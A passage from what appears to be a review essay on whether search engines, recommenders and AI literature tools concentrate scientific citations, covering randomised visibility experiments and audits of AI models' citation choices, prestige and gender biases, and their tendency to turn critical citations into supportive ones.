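To correct for growth, Kim and colleagues randomly sampled each year's papers and citations down to 1996 numbers. Most of the apparent spreading disappeared, leaving concentration roughly flat in the social sciences, the humanities, and mathematics and computer science. Health research was the exception, as its citations did spread out until about 2005, so the figures for medicine in Larivière and colleagues' paper are probably not just a product of growth. Concentration in health has risen since 2007, as measured by the corrected HHI.

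### Google Scholar and the age of cited work

Google Scholar, launched in 2004, sorts results by relevance and gives citation counts heavy weight, whereas traditional databases listed the newest papers first. Martin-Martin, Orduna-Malea and colleagues (2018), in *Can we use Google Scholar to identify highly-cited documents?*, ran a generic search for each publication year from 1950 to 2013 and found a correlation of −0.67 between a document's citations and its position in the results, meaning that more-cited documents tended to appear nearer the top. Word matching probably counts for more in searches on a specific question, but ranking this way is close to the search step that raises the power in Price's model.

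*On the Shoulders of Giants* (Verstak, Acharya and colleagues, 2014), a study by seven Google employees, reports that 36% of citations in 2013 went to papers at least ten years old, up from 28% in 1990. The share rose in 231 of 261 subject categories, though it hardly changed in chemistry and engineering overall. It grew about twice as much from 2002 to 2013 as from 1990 to 2001. The number of papers published each year nearly tripled between 1990 and 2013, which should have drawn citations towards recent work. Verstak and colleagues therefore attribute the rise to old papers having become easier to find and read, and say that their results contradict Evans.

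In a companion paper, quoted in PLOS's *Google Scholar risks and alternatives* (2019), the Google team also reported that non-elite journals had gained a larger share of citations in most research areas. Google had a stake in both results, but the finding about age holds up in other data. *Back to the past* (Martín-Martín, Orduna-Malea and colleagues, 2016) took the cited half-life, the median age of the papers cited in a given year, from a different database. In physiology, for instance, it rose from 7.2 years in 2003 to 8.7 in 2013.

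Martín-Martín and colleagues suggest that Google Scholar, and not only easier access, contributed to the rise in citations to older papers, because it lists highly cited papers first, these are mostly old, and users seldom look past the first page of results. If so, the ranking leads scientists to cite what others have already cited. That would be Evans's mechanism, but here it would make references older, whereas he found that they became newer.

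The timing fits this hypothesis only loosely. References have been getting older since the mid-1960s, and in Verstak and colleagues' data the rise sped up around 2000, about four years before Google Scholar existed. Martín-Martín and colleagues mention another possible cause, a shift in funding from basic to applied research, which would leave fewer new theoretical papers to cite.

Drivas (2024), in *The role of online search platforms in scientific diffusion*, found that older papers did gain citations after the launch, and considers this consistent with both easier searching and ranking. A study described by the LSE Impact Blog (2025) made a closer comparison by matching papers from the 1950s and 1960s with newer ones whose citations had followed a similar pattern, so that general growth in citations would affect both groups. But according to Evans's data, publishers increasingly put journal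 issues from the 1940s, 1950s and 1960s online in 2004 and 2005. Even with matching, a jump in citations to those papers could come from the search engine, the scanning of old volumes, or both.

### Uncited papers and the long-run trend

The clearest long-run change is that fewer papers go uncited. In *The Memory of Science*, Pan, Petersen and colleagues (2016) analysed 837 million references and found that about 30% of science papers from 1980 were still uncited after five years, compared with about 10% of those from 2005. More papers were published and reference lists grew longer, so the total number of references doubled roughly every 12 years. Pan and colleagues conclude that the decline in uncited papers is enough to explain why citation inequality fell.

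A study's result can depend on whether it counts uncited papers. For example, if two of ten papers have ten citations each and the other eight have none, the Gini coefficient is 0.80 for all ten papers and 0 for the two cited ones. If six of the uncited papers then gain one citation each, the coefficient falls to 0.62 for all ten papers but rises to 0.52 for the eight now cited. A study that ignored uncited papers would therefore report a sharp rise in concentration, even though citations had spread out.

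Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, found this reversal in real data from 1980 to 2020. The Gini coefficient for references made each year fell when they included uncited papers and rose by 4% to 7% when they excluded them. They prefer to include uncited papers because journals judged them worth publishing. The share of citations going to the top 10% of papers, which does not depend on that choice, fell from 50% to 44%, while the top 1% kept about a tenth of all citations throughout.

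*The narrowing of literature use and the restricted mobility of papers* (Varga, 2022) argues that a growing share of papers has collected at least a few citations since the mid-1990s. It also argues that citations have become more concentrated since 1970 among papers with at least two, apart from a dip in the mid-1990s. Varga's measure leaves out the least-cited papers, so some of that increase in concentration may come from the arithmetic shown in the ten-paper example.

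Varga's other finding, which matters more for how consensus forms, is that a paper's early rank among papers of the same age now predicts its later rank better than it used to, so papers that start slowly are less likely to rise. In Varga's model, the concentration of citations alone produces this effect, because when papers start with very different citation counts, one rarely overtakes another by chance. Varga suspects that recommendation tools based on citation counts have strengthened the effect over the past two decades, but did not test this.

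### What a trend can say about a tool

Google Scholar cannot have started the rise in the age of references, which was under way 40 years earlier, and online journals cannot have started a concentration of citations that Varga dates from 1970. If most scientists adopt a tool and the top-decile share of citations keeps falling, any concentrating effect of the tool is probably weaker than whatever is spreading citations out.

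Attributing a change to a tool is much harder, because many other things affect the totals. Kozlowski and colleagues trace much of the fall in uncited papers to Europe and Asia's growing role in research. Varga links the mid-1990s dip to biochemistry and genetics, and possibly to the Human Genome Project. The number of papers is still growing, so an uncorrected HHI would tend to fall after AI literature tools arrived even if those tools were narrowing what people cite. Comparing adopters with similar non-adopters isolates a tool's effect better, and experiments that randomly choose which papers to make more visible isolate it better still.

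Even a well-measured effect on citations would not show what that effect means for scientific agreement. Stevan Harnad, an advocate of open access, replied to Evans that researchers who can read everything are free to cite only the best of it, in which case narrower citing would be an improvement. Varga also allows that concentrated citations may be a sign that scientists identify important findings faster. Citation counts cannot settle this, since authors may cite papers they have not read. PLOS gives the example of a researcher named Stang, who criticized a scale for rating the quality of studies. Of 96 systematic reviews that cited the critique, 94 cited it to justify using the scale.

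## Experiments on what gets read and cited

Several experiments randomly varied which work scientists saw. Most did not test AI summaries, but some tested something similar, such as a free overview of a topic or a short list of new papers.

### The Wikipedia trial

Only about 0.01% of scientific papers cite Wikipedia, so citations are a poor measure of its influence on research. In *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) looked for that influence in the wording of papers instead.

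Researchers took topics from chemistry courses at leading universities and found that Wikipedia covered 93% of the advanced undergraduate topics but only 47% of the master's-level ones. PhD students then wrote 43 short articles on missing topics, such as the synthesis of hydrastine, a plant compound. In January 2015 the researchers uploaded a randomly chosen half and held back the rest. The articles averaged about 240 words and two or three academic references, and each uploaded one drew more than 4,400 views a month.

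Thompson and Hanley compared all 43 articles with papers in 50 chemistry journals. They used papers from the six months before the upload and from a six-month period that began three months after it. For each pair of texts they counted the words, gave rare words more weight, and calculated a similarity score from 0% (no words in common) to 100% (the same words in the same proportions).

New papers normally become less similar to any fixed text as research moves on. In the 2018 version of the analysis, papers became less similar to the held-back articles by 0.08 percentage points but more similar to the uploaded ones by 0.04, so the estimated effect of being on Wikipedia is 0.12 points. From simulations, Thompson and Hanley concluded that this amounts to about one in every 830 meaningful words in related papers. They had estimated one in 300 in their first version. In the 2019 version, they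 instead estimated that each Wikipedia article influenced around 250 papers to some extent.

These figures are hard to compare because Thompson and Hanley changed their method of counting words from one version to the next. Dividing each effect by the similarity before the upload gives 1.5% for the first version, 1.1% for the second and 2.2% for the third. The direction of the result was the same in all three versions, but its size is uncertain by about a factor of two.

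The effect was clearest in introductions, results and conclusions, and weak or absent in methods sections. Chemists seem to have used the articles much as they would a review, to explain how their work fits into the field. The trial cannot rule out an effect on the experiments themselves, since chemists probably plan most of them more than nine months before publication. A rougher, correlational comparison in the 2019 version suggests that a new Wikipedia article influences the literature about half as much as a new review article does.

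Thompson and Hanley chose articles at random, which also randomized which papers would appear in Wikipedia's reference lists. They reported no effect on citations to those papers in 2017, a gain of 21% that could have been chance in 2018, and a gain of 91% in 2019. The last two estimates come from the same 107 papers but different models. The 21% comes from a model of the logarithm of citations, which limits the influence of extreme cases, while the 91% comes from models that compare average counts, which a few highly cited papers can dominate.

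Another reason to doubt the 91% figure is that the models behind it don't adjust for how many citations the papers already had. In the 2018 analysis, that adjustment almost eliminated the link between a Wikipedia article's page views and citations to its references. Papers that started with more citations also gained more from page views, so if Wikipedia does bring citations, it may strengthen the Matthew effect.

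The trial does not clearly show whether free summaries help most where journal access is poor. In the first version, the effect was larger for authors in poorer countries, except the poorest quarter, where there was none. In both later versions, it was largest for authors in the richest countries. Thompson and Hanley think the most likely reason is that people in poor countries use Wikipedia less. Readers may also need access to the journals to benefit fully from an article that cites them.

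A second batch of 45 articles, on econometrics, attracted only about 100 views a month each and had no clear effect, so the main result comes from one field. A similarity score also measures wording, not belief. Because specialists wrote the articles with care, the trial did not test how far a mistake would spread.

The same design has since shown an effect outside science. For *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (2024), Thompson, Luo and colleagues had law school staff and students summarise 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions, then put a random 77 of the summaries on Wikipedia. Judges then cited those cases over 20% more often, according to The Independent's *Wikipedia articles are heavily influencing judges' decisions, study finds*, and their judgments echoed the summaries' wording. The effect appeared in the High Court, which has a heavier caseload, but not in the two courts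 above it. Time pressure may explain the difference. If so, the busiest scientists would also be the most likely to rely on a ready-made summary.

### First place on a list

Physicists commonly post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive that sends readers a list of new papers in their field each weekday. In the early 2000s the list followed the order of submission, and papers that arrived after 4 p.m. US Eastern time went onto the next day's list. An author who submitted just after the cutoff could therefore expect to appear at or near the top.

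Haque and Ginsparg (2009) studied 23,165 astrophysics papers from 2002 to 2004. Several years later, papers that had appeared first on their day's list had a median citation count 83% higher than those lower down. Much of the gap arose because authors rushed to submit their best work just after the deadline. Papers submitted within ten minutes after the deadline had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for those submitted more than half an hour after it.

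To separate visibility from quality, Haque and Ginsparg looked at papers that reached the top of the archive's daily list even though their authors had not rushed to submit, usually because few others had submitted early that day. Those in the top three places had a median of 12 citations, against 9 for papers in places 10 to 40. Papers that came first by accident received 44% more citations in astrophysics, and 38% and 71% more in two branches of particle physics. The archive does not record the daily order, so a single day's prominence affected citations for years. The comparison is not fully random, however, since days with few early submissions may differ from other days in ways that also affect citations.

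*Last but not Least* (2010) reports that papers near the end of the list also gained readers and citations. One likely reason is that arXiv has a second page that shows recent papers in reverse order, and roughly 75% of mathematicians and 85% of computer scientists using the website read that page instead.

Every Monday the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) emails a list of its new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. Until September 2015 the order was close to random, because it depended on when staff finished checking each paper, which authors could not predict. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) compared papers from the same week and found that the one listed first got 33% more views, about 30% more downloads and 27% more citations. The average paper had about 14 citations, so being listed first added roughly three or four.

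Among papers listed below first place, those in lower positions got fewer views and downloads but not fewer citations. Feenberg and colleagues think that readers short of time skim the first few entries and sometimes the last. The NBER has since randomised the order of the list.

These readers were specialists looking at perhaps 20 or 30 papers in their own field, and the order of the list still affected which papers they paid attention to. The studies compare papers within a list, so they cannot show whether first place creates extra reading or takes it from the papers below. Either way, the leading paper's share of citations rises for a reason unrelated to its merits.

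### Newspapers and tweets

Attention from outside a field can also affect citations. When a strike stopped publication of the *New York Times* in 1978, its science reporters kept writing stories about papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Researchers could therefore compare papers whose stories were published with papers whose stories were not. Thompson and Hanley recount that publishing a story raised the paper's citations in the first year by about 73%.

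The evidence for social media is weaker. *The Use of Twitter by Medical Journals*, a review, counted six studies in which papers with more tweets had more citations and two that found no significant link. *The Patterns and Impact of Social Media Exposure of Journal Publications*, for example, found that gastroenterology papers averaged 36.9 citations if their journals had tweeted them and 27.4 if not. But journals may well tweet the papers they expect to do best, which would be cited more anyway.

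In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, biologists with large followings on Twitter (now X) repeatedly picked five papers from the same month and journal and tweeted one of them at random, until they had tweeted ten papers from each of 11 journals. People downloaded the tweeted papers 2.6 to 3.9 times as often as the others immediately afterwards. Three years later, the tweeted papers had 7% more citations in one database and 12% more in another, but these differences could be due to chance.

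A trial by the Thoracic Surgery Social Media Network had the opposite result. The network tweeted half of 112 surgery papers, and within a year the tweeted papers had gained 3.1 citations on average, compared with 0.7 for the rest. A few tweets are unlikely to have caused a fourfold difference when a story in the *New York Times* increased citations by 73%. But citation counts vary so much from paper to paper that the biologists' trial could easily have missed a real gain of 10%.

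In the biologists' Twitter trial, downloads roughly tripled but citations hardly rose. In the NBER newsletter, about 30% more downloads came with 27% more citations. The difference is probably because the newsletter reaches people who write economics papers, while many who follow a popular biologist never write a paper on the subject. Downloads are therefore a poor substitute for citations as a measure of influence on a field. Some trials, such as *To tweet or not to tweet, that is the question* (Maggio, Leroux and Artino, 2019), were designed to measure only page views and downloads.

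### Visible popularity

A tweet or a place on a list draws attention to a paper, but a citation count also shows how many others have used it. The clearest experiment on that kind of signal used songs. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the results of Music Lab, a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero in every world.

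In the worlds with visible counts, downloads were more unequal, and different songs became the most popular in different worlds. Both effects grew when the site sorted the songs by downloads instead of scattering them across the page. Sorting by downloads is similar to how Google Scholar tends to rank highly cited papers higher.

Salganik and his colleagues measured a song's quality by its downloads among visitors who couldn't see download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere in the rankings. One song that ranked 26th for quality came first in one group that saw the counts and 40th in another.

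Price's model of citations already predicts the inequality. The Music Lab experiment showed that success also depends partly on luck, which an observer of only one of its worlds could not detect. Science has only one history, so nobody can check which of a field's standard references would have stayed obscure if a few early readers had chosen differently.

In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts reversed the rankings, so that new visitors saw the least popular songs as the most popular. Many songs then became more or less popular in line with their false rank. The best songs recovered over time, but visitors downloaded fewer songs overall. Scientists should be better than music fans at correcting such mistakes because they can test a claim rather than just say whether they like it, but they lose this advantage when they cite a paper without examining it.

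Recommender systems use earlier people's choices to decide what the next person sees. The large randomised trials come mainly from shopping and entertainment sites, not from research libraries. In 2019 Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar published an experiment at a North American retailer with more than 80,000 products and over a million users. Suggestions based on what other customers had viewed or bought concentrated sales on fewer products, even though individual customers could end up buying a wider range than before.

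The same thing could happen with papers. Suppose ten scientists each read a different paper, so that reading is evenly spread, with an HHI of 0.10. If a recommender leads all ten to the same two additional papers, each scientist reads three papers instead of one, but those two papers account for 20 of the 30 readings and the HHI rises to 0.23. Every scientist could truthfully report that the tool had broadened their reading. A recommender that matched papers by content alone would not necessarily have this effect. Haque and Ginsparg, who had studied the effect of one day at the top of a list, ended their paper by remarking on the dangers of recommender systems.

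### Public pages and private answers

AI summaries, like the articles in the Wikipedia trial, are short, free overviews with a few references, and scientists can consult them while writing a paper without mentioning them. A count of papers that cite ChatGPT would therefore miss most of its influence, just as a count of papers that cite Wikipedia would have missed the effect that Thompson and Hanley measured. They found the influence mainly in the parts of a paper where authors describe what their field knows. If AI summaries work the same way, they could change how scientists describe the state of agreement in their field before the summaries change any experiment.

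The results of the list experiments probably apply to AI answers as well. Economists and physicists paid more attention to whatever came first in a list, even when the order meant nothing, and an AI answer that mentions a dozen papers has to put one of them first. Readers may also take an AI tool's ordering as a judgement of quality, which would strengthen the effect.

A Wikipedia article is one public text, so a reader who finds a mistake can fix it for everyone who reads it later. This does not always happen, and *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) documents that citations of retracted papers often go uncorrected. Even then, the mistake is publicly visible. By contrast, a scientist who spots an error in an AI answer can usually correct it only for themselves. A colleague who asks the same question may get the same error, and neither knows what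 the other has read.

AI answers also vary between users, as Asta's changing reference lists showed. If they vary a lot, users are like visitors to separate Music Lab worlds, and their reading could spread out more than if they all consulted the same Wikipedia page. If the tools keep returning to the same well-known papers and only the wording differs, users are closer to visitors in a single world, who all see the same popular songs at the top.

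Thompson and Hanley's method for tracing Wikipedia's influence on scientific papers is hard to apply to AI tools. They held back half of their articles and looked for the wording of each article in later papers. An AI tool writes a new text for each question, so an equivalent trial would have to randomise which scientists get the tool, or which papers it can retrieve, and then look for shared references and claims instead of shared words.

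## Tests of which papers AI models choose

Researchers can test which papers a model tends to cite by asking it to choose many times and comparing its picks with a baseline. The baseline may be the references that human authors chose for the same text, random picks from the same list, or the model's own picks before the researchers changed a detail such as the journal name.

### References from memory

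In the simplest test, a model suggests references without searching or being given papers to choose from. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 this way. The models received the abstract and introduction of each of 166 machine-learning papers, without the reference list, and had to suggest a reference for each citation in the text. The papers appeared online after GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 could not have memorised their reference lists.

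About 64% of GPT-4's suggestions matched a real paper in Semantic Scholar. The median citation count of these papers was 1,326 higher than that of the references the human authors chose. The gap remained after adjusting for publication year, title length, number of authors and venue, and the pattern was the same for the other two models.

GPT-4 usually stayed on the subject but picked better-known papers than the authors had. Only about 7% of its suggestions were the exact reference the authors had used at that point in the text. More than half of the suggested papers that existed were not on the authors' reference list but had citation links to papers on it or to other suggestions, and few had no such links.

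The check against Semantic Scholar could have exaggerated the gap. A model can usually reproduce a famous paper's title exactly, because the title appears many times in its training data. It is more likely to garble an obscure paper's title, which then matches nothing and drops out of the comparison. Where GPT-4 invented a reference, the human authors had tended to cite a less well-known paper. But the gap was still 1,257 citations when Algaba and colleagues counted only the places where GPT-4 had named a real paper. When they asked GPT-4 to replace its invented references, the share of real papers rose to 86%, and the replacements were much like the earlier suggestions.

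Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, repeated the exercise with GPT-4o on 10,000 papers from many fields. The model's 274,951 suggested references again favoured highly cited work, more strongly than the human references did. They matched each paper's subject about as closely as the human references and included fewer self-citations.

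Newer models also favour well-known papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, a 2026 audit of ten of them, reports that the real papers they suggested had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in the same fields. This comparison overstates the bias, because human authors also favour highly cited papers. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) finds that the papers models cite have 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those human authors cite.

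Between 77% and 92% of the real papers named in the ten-model audit were free to read, compared with roughly half of all papers. The two models that invented the most references also named papers with the lowest median citation counts. This suggests that models that name less famous papers get more of their references wrong. If so, training a model not to invent references could push it further towards famous work.

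In *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, Liu, Elekes and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 100,000 physicists and found a similar unevenness, with the models more likely to recognise physicists who had greater scholarly impact.

### Choosing from a fixed list

Models might favour famous papers only because they remember them better. Alemohammad and colleagues designed a test in which models chose papers without searching for them or seeing signs of prestige, and could rely little on memory. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. Each had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded obscure papers and classics.

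Each prompt used a random panel of 30 papers. The model was given their real titles and abstracts with invented surnames and reassigned years, but no journals or citation counts. It had to write a short review or position piece that cited at most ten of the 30. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each did this 120 times.

The baseline, called the null model, shows what indifferent choice would look like. It uses the same panels and the same number of citations, but picks the papers at random. About 1,200 citations spread over 120 papers comes to ten each, but luck makes the split uneven. The top twelve papers, a tenth of the total, end up with 15.6% of the citations, or about 16 each. All eleven models gave their top twelve a much larger share:

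| Model | Share of citations to top twelve papers | Papers never cited (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.8% | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini | 28.5% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.5% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1% | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.4% | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2% | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24.3% | 5 |
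| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 2 |
| Random picks | 15.6% | 0 |

The twelve papers that Gemini 2.5 Pro cited most received about 30 citations each. The average paper appeared in only 30 panels, so the model cited these papers nearly every time it could. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never cited 20 of the papers, but random picking never left more than one uncited in 4,000 simulations. The smallest and oldest models were closest to random, so these tests don't suggest that better models spread their citations more evenly.

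The concentration disappeared in a pilot without the limit of ten, where the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers. This is partly arithmetic, because if a model cites 25 of 30 papers, even one that it cites every time gets only a fifth more citations than average. With a limit of ten, such a paper can get three times the average. A model's preferences can therefore affect citations much more in short summaries than in systematic reviews, which aim to include every eligible study.

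### One preference shared by eleven models

To compare the models' preferences, Alemohammad and colleagues calculated how much more or less often than chance each model cited each paper. The eleven models' scores had an average correlation of 0.65, or 0.71 after correction for noise. A single shared pattern explained 68% to 73% of the variation across models. Models from different companies agreed nearly as closely (0.63 to 0.70) as models from the same company (0.77 to 0.83). All eleven cited the same paper from the same panel 2.5% of the time, compared with about five times in a million if they had chosen independently.

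A model's answers can vary while the same papers come up most often across many of them. When GPT-5 mini repeated the task on identical panels, its overall preferences hardly changed (a correlation of 0.97), but two lists of ten for the same panel had only about seven papers in common. Asta's changing reference lists are therefore weak evidence that its users see different literatures.

Two random lists of ten papers from this collection share 0.83 papers on average, and two lists by the same model shared about 0.5 more. This excess also measures concentration in this test, because lists can overlap more than they would by chance only if some papers are cited more than their share. Dividing the prompts equally among all eleven models removed only 28% of the excess.

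The best mix of models used only the three that concentrated least, and it still left 55% of the excess concentration. The best single model left 60%, so combining several models reduced the excess only slightly more than choosing the best one.

### The comparison with experts

To test whether any competent reader would prefer the same papers, Alemohammad and colleagues gave the same panels, with the same limit of ten, to eight researchers who knew the subject. They completed 53 of the 120 prompts, and one person did 41 of those. The researchers' top twelve papers received 18.9% of their citations, compared with 18.7% for random picks. The random figure is higher than 15.6% because luck matters more with fewer panels. On the same 53 panels, the models' top twelve received 24.5% to 31.9% of the models' citations.

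The experts only selected papers, while the models also wrote text around them. Alemohammad and colleagues therefore reran the models and asked for only a list of papers. The models still concentrated their citations, and two of them never cited 53 of the 120 papers.

The comparison shows that the models chose differently from these experts, but it doesn't show that the experts chose well. The experts' picks looked random. The papers they favoured in one half of their prompts did not predict the ones they favoured in the other half (reliability of 0.03, compared with 0.86 to 0.95 for the models). Analysed alone, the picks of the person who did 41 prompts also matched random choice.

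A specialist with settled views on which papers matter should cite some of them repeatedly, while someone who thought all 30 equally suitable, or who chose in a hurry, would not. Alemohammad and colleagues claim only that any preference the experts shared was probably at most 7.5% as strong as the average model's.

### When model-written papers join the pool

AI models now write papers as well as choose them. Alemohammad and colleagues simulated this by running the task for 12 rounds with eight OpenAI and Google models, adding 120 model-written papers to the pool after each round. They left out the Claude models, which did not keep to the limit of ten. In the final round, the 120 real papers made up 8% of the pool of 1,440.

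Even random picks become more concentrated as the pool grows, because each paper appears less often and chance has a larger effect. By the last round, the top-decile share had risen to 29.1% for random picks and was between 31% and 40% for the models.

When a real paper appeared in a panel, the models became more likely to cite it over the rounds, although no label marked it as real. Its chance of being cited rose from 33% in the first round to an average of 63% in the last, while under random picking it stayed near 32%. Part of the reason is competition among real papers, since within a single round, a given real paper was more likely to be cited in panels that happened to contain fewer other real ones.

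Real papers became so rare that their share of all citations fell from 100% to 15.6%, which was still nearly twice their share of the pool. The models' preference for real papers may reflect quality, since the model-written papers were short pieces based on other papers' abstracts. The models also agreed much less about which model-written papers to cite (a correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.68 for real papers).

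The simulation omits the feedback in Price's model. A citation never made a paper more likely to appear in a later panel, so a real search tool could concentrate citations further.

### Prestige and gender

In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the signals that Alemohammad's team had hidden. They asked eight models 250 questions on 25 computer-science topics. For each question, a model chose one of ten papers after seeing their titles, abstracts, venues, citation counts, and authors with their institutions and h-indices. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) Jinadu's team then kept each paper's title and abstract but swapped the other details between high- and low-prestige papers.

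After the swap, the models recommended a different paper 39.2% of the time, ranging from 22% for GPT-5.4 to 63% for Llama 3.1, a small open model. Prestige probably does not explain all of these changes. The models ran with default settings, which can produce different answers to the same question, and the 39.2% includes any such variation.

The models' choice of papers is a clearer sign of bias. The high-prestige papers made up 30% of the candidates and received 52% of the recommendations when shown with their true details. When shown with low-prestige details, the same papers received 32.5%, so their high-prestige details accounted for much of their advantage.

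False prestige alone had less effect. When Jinadu and colleagues added false elite details to mid-ranking papers, the models chose those papers 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance.

In a pilot with three small models, venue had the most influence on which papers they chose, followed by the authors' h-indices. Citation counts had less influence, and institutions had almost none. A tool that hid citation counts but showed journal names would therefore leave the strongest influence in place.

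Telling the models to judge papers solely by their abstracts lowered the rate of changed picks from 44% to 31%. A milder instruction to ignore fame and citation counts slightly raised the rate in the three most capable models. The abstract-only instruction reduced mentions of prestige in the models' explanations by 24 percentage points, but reduced changed picks by only 13. The reasons an AI tool gives for recommending a paper are therefore a poor guide to whether prestige affected the choice.

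The test also measured how often two models recommended the same paper. This happened 43.9% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from random choice, and more than 60% of the time for pairs among the three most capable models. Some of this agreement is desirable, since the questions were specific and some papers answered them better than others.

Authors' names can also influence which papers models choose. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) took 660 articles from 22 fields and asked four models to pick the ten most relevant papers from lists of each article's real references. The study replaced the authors' names with clearly male or clearly female ones, so that the same paper appeared under both kinds of name.

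GPT-4o favoured papers with male author names. When men were the minority on a list, it picked their papers about 9% more often than it picked women's papers when women were the minority. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku tended to favour whichever gender was more common on the list, by about 4% in Sonnet's case. No model showed a significant bias when a list had equal numbers of men and women. Telling the models to treat authors neutrally made little difference.

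These effects are small compared with the concentration in the knowledge-distillation test, and the models are no longer current. Still, favouring the majority would reinforce the imbalance in any field where one gender writes most of the papers. He notes that other work found weaker gender and country biases in AI recommendations than in human citations, so the direction of the effect may depend on the task.

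### What Asta cites

Asta searches the literature before it writes, so its citations depend less on a model's memory. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked Asta ten questions, and in the first round it cited 262 papers. Of these, 56 had more than 100 citations and 28 had none. The median citation count for each question ranged from 4 to 62, far below the medians for models that cite from memory. Part of the difference comes from the subject, since the questions were about the study of science, a fairly small field. There were no human reference lists for the same questions, so it is unclear whether Asta favoured well-known papers more than a human reviewer would.

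The journals *Scientometrics* and *PLoS ONE* and the archive arXiv together supplied 29% of the references. *Scientometrics* specialises in the subject, but the other two cover many fields. Both are free to read, and Asta searches the full text only of open-access papers, which may partly explain their prominence. If so, search favours open-access papers, as the ten-model audit found that models do when they cite from memory.

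In half of the reports, Asta cited more papers than it had marked as relevant during the search. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa infer that the system adds and drops papers while it writes, through an undisclosed process.

Ai2 also publishes citation counts for all of Asta's reports. About 113,000 questions produced roughly 4 million citations to 2.1 million publications, an average of fewer than two citations per publication. Together, the reports cite a very wide literature, more than half of it published since 2020. But users ask about everything from medicine to education, so citations could still be heavily concentrated within each topic, where scientific agreement forms.

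### Bias or sound judgement

In the knowledge-distillation test, the shared preference depended mainly on the papers' content. Alemohammad and colleagues had models reword every title and abstract, and GPT-5 mini's preferences barely changed when the rewording kept the meaning. When they moved each title and abstract to a record with a different surname, year and place in the lists, the preference moved with the text. Content accounted for about 90% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences, and the other displayed details, mostly the invented surnames, accounted for about 5%.

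The favoured papers tended to describe core methods, while the neglected ones tended to apply them to particular problems. "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" was near the top and a paper on 3D object detection was near the bottom. Favouring core methods is defensible in a general review of knowledge distillation. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models learned this preference from past citations or assess independently what a citable paper looks like, because a model can still recognise a reworded paper from its training data.

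Even a sensible preference can narrow a literature if every reviewer shares it, because nearly all the reviews would then omit the same papers. The loss would be greatest where many papers are about equally good, because a small but consistent preference would decide which ones readers see.

Testing whether the models picked the better papers requires an independent measure of quality. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) uses expert recommendations, asking models to distinguish 4,994 biomedical articles that experts had recommended at least three times from 4,538 articles with no recommendations. The knowledge-distillation test has no independent measure, and its eight experts' choices can't serve as one because they look random.

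The test also covers only one topic, with the same broad request repeated 120 times. This design provides good evidence of a shared preference and rules out search rankings and visible fame as the cause, but it provides much less evidence of how strong the preference would be elsewhere. A narrow question, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure in people with diabetes, may have only a few relevant papers, which leaves less room for general preferences. Scientists in a field also ask different questions, so the lists they receive would overlap less than 120 answers to the same question.

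Results can differ widely between topics, even within computer science. In the prestige test, the share of recommendations that changed after the swap ranged from 16% for papers on attention mechanisms, a component of AI models, to 58% for papers on text summarization. Results in medicine or history could differ more.

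## Tests of how AI summaries describe findings

Many readers of an AI summary don't read the papers it describes, so a summary that omits a criticism or a condition can change what a field believes even if every reference is real and relevant. Researchers have tested these summaries by comparing them with the original papers, with what human experts wrote about the same papers, and with the same model's answer to the same question on another try.

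### Criticism that turns into support

*Citing Less Critically* compared what models and human authors write about the work they cite. The researchers took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing and found 63,944 places where the papers cited other work. They removed each citing sentence and gave six models the paper's title, the section heading, the sentences before and after the gap, and the number of works the removed sentence had cited. Each model had to name that many real papers and write a replacement sentence. Another model then labelled the human and AI sentences separately as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it, or merely mentioning it.

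Of the human citations, 21% were supporting, 19% contrasting and 60% neutral mentions. The models wrote a smaller share of contrasting citations, ranging from 11% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Maverick to 17% for DeepSeek-V3.2, with GPT-5.1 at 14%. Five of the six models also wrote a larger share of supporting citations, and GPT-5.1 had the highest at 41%. In one case, the human authors cited work showing that language models fail at a practical form of "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others think. GPT-5.1 cited a different paper in its place and wrote that such abilities can emerge in language models.

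When the human sentence was contrasting, the models' replacement was also contrasting only 35% to 51% of the time, and it was supporting 12% to 31% of the time. The models replaced supporting sentences with contrasting ones in 4% to 8% of cases. Part of this difference is expected, because a model that writes far more supporting than contrasting sentences will change contrasting to supporting more often than the reverse, even if it guesses.

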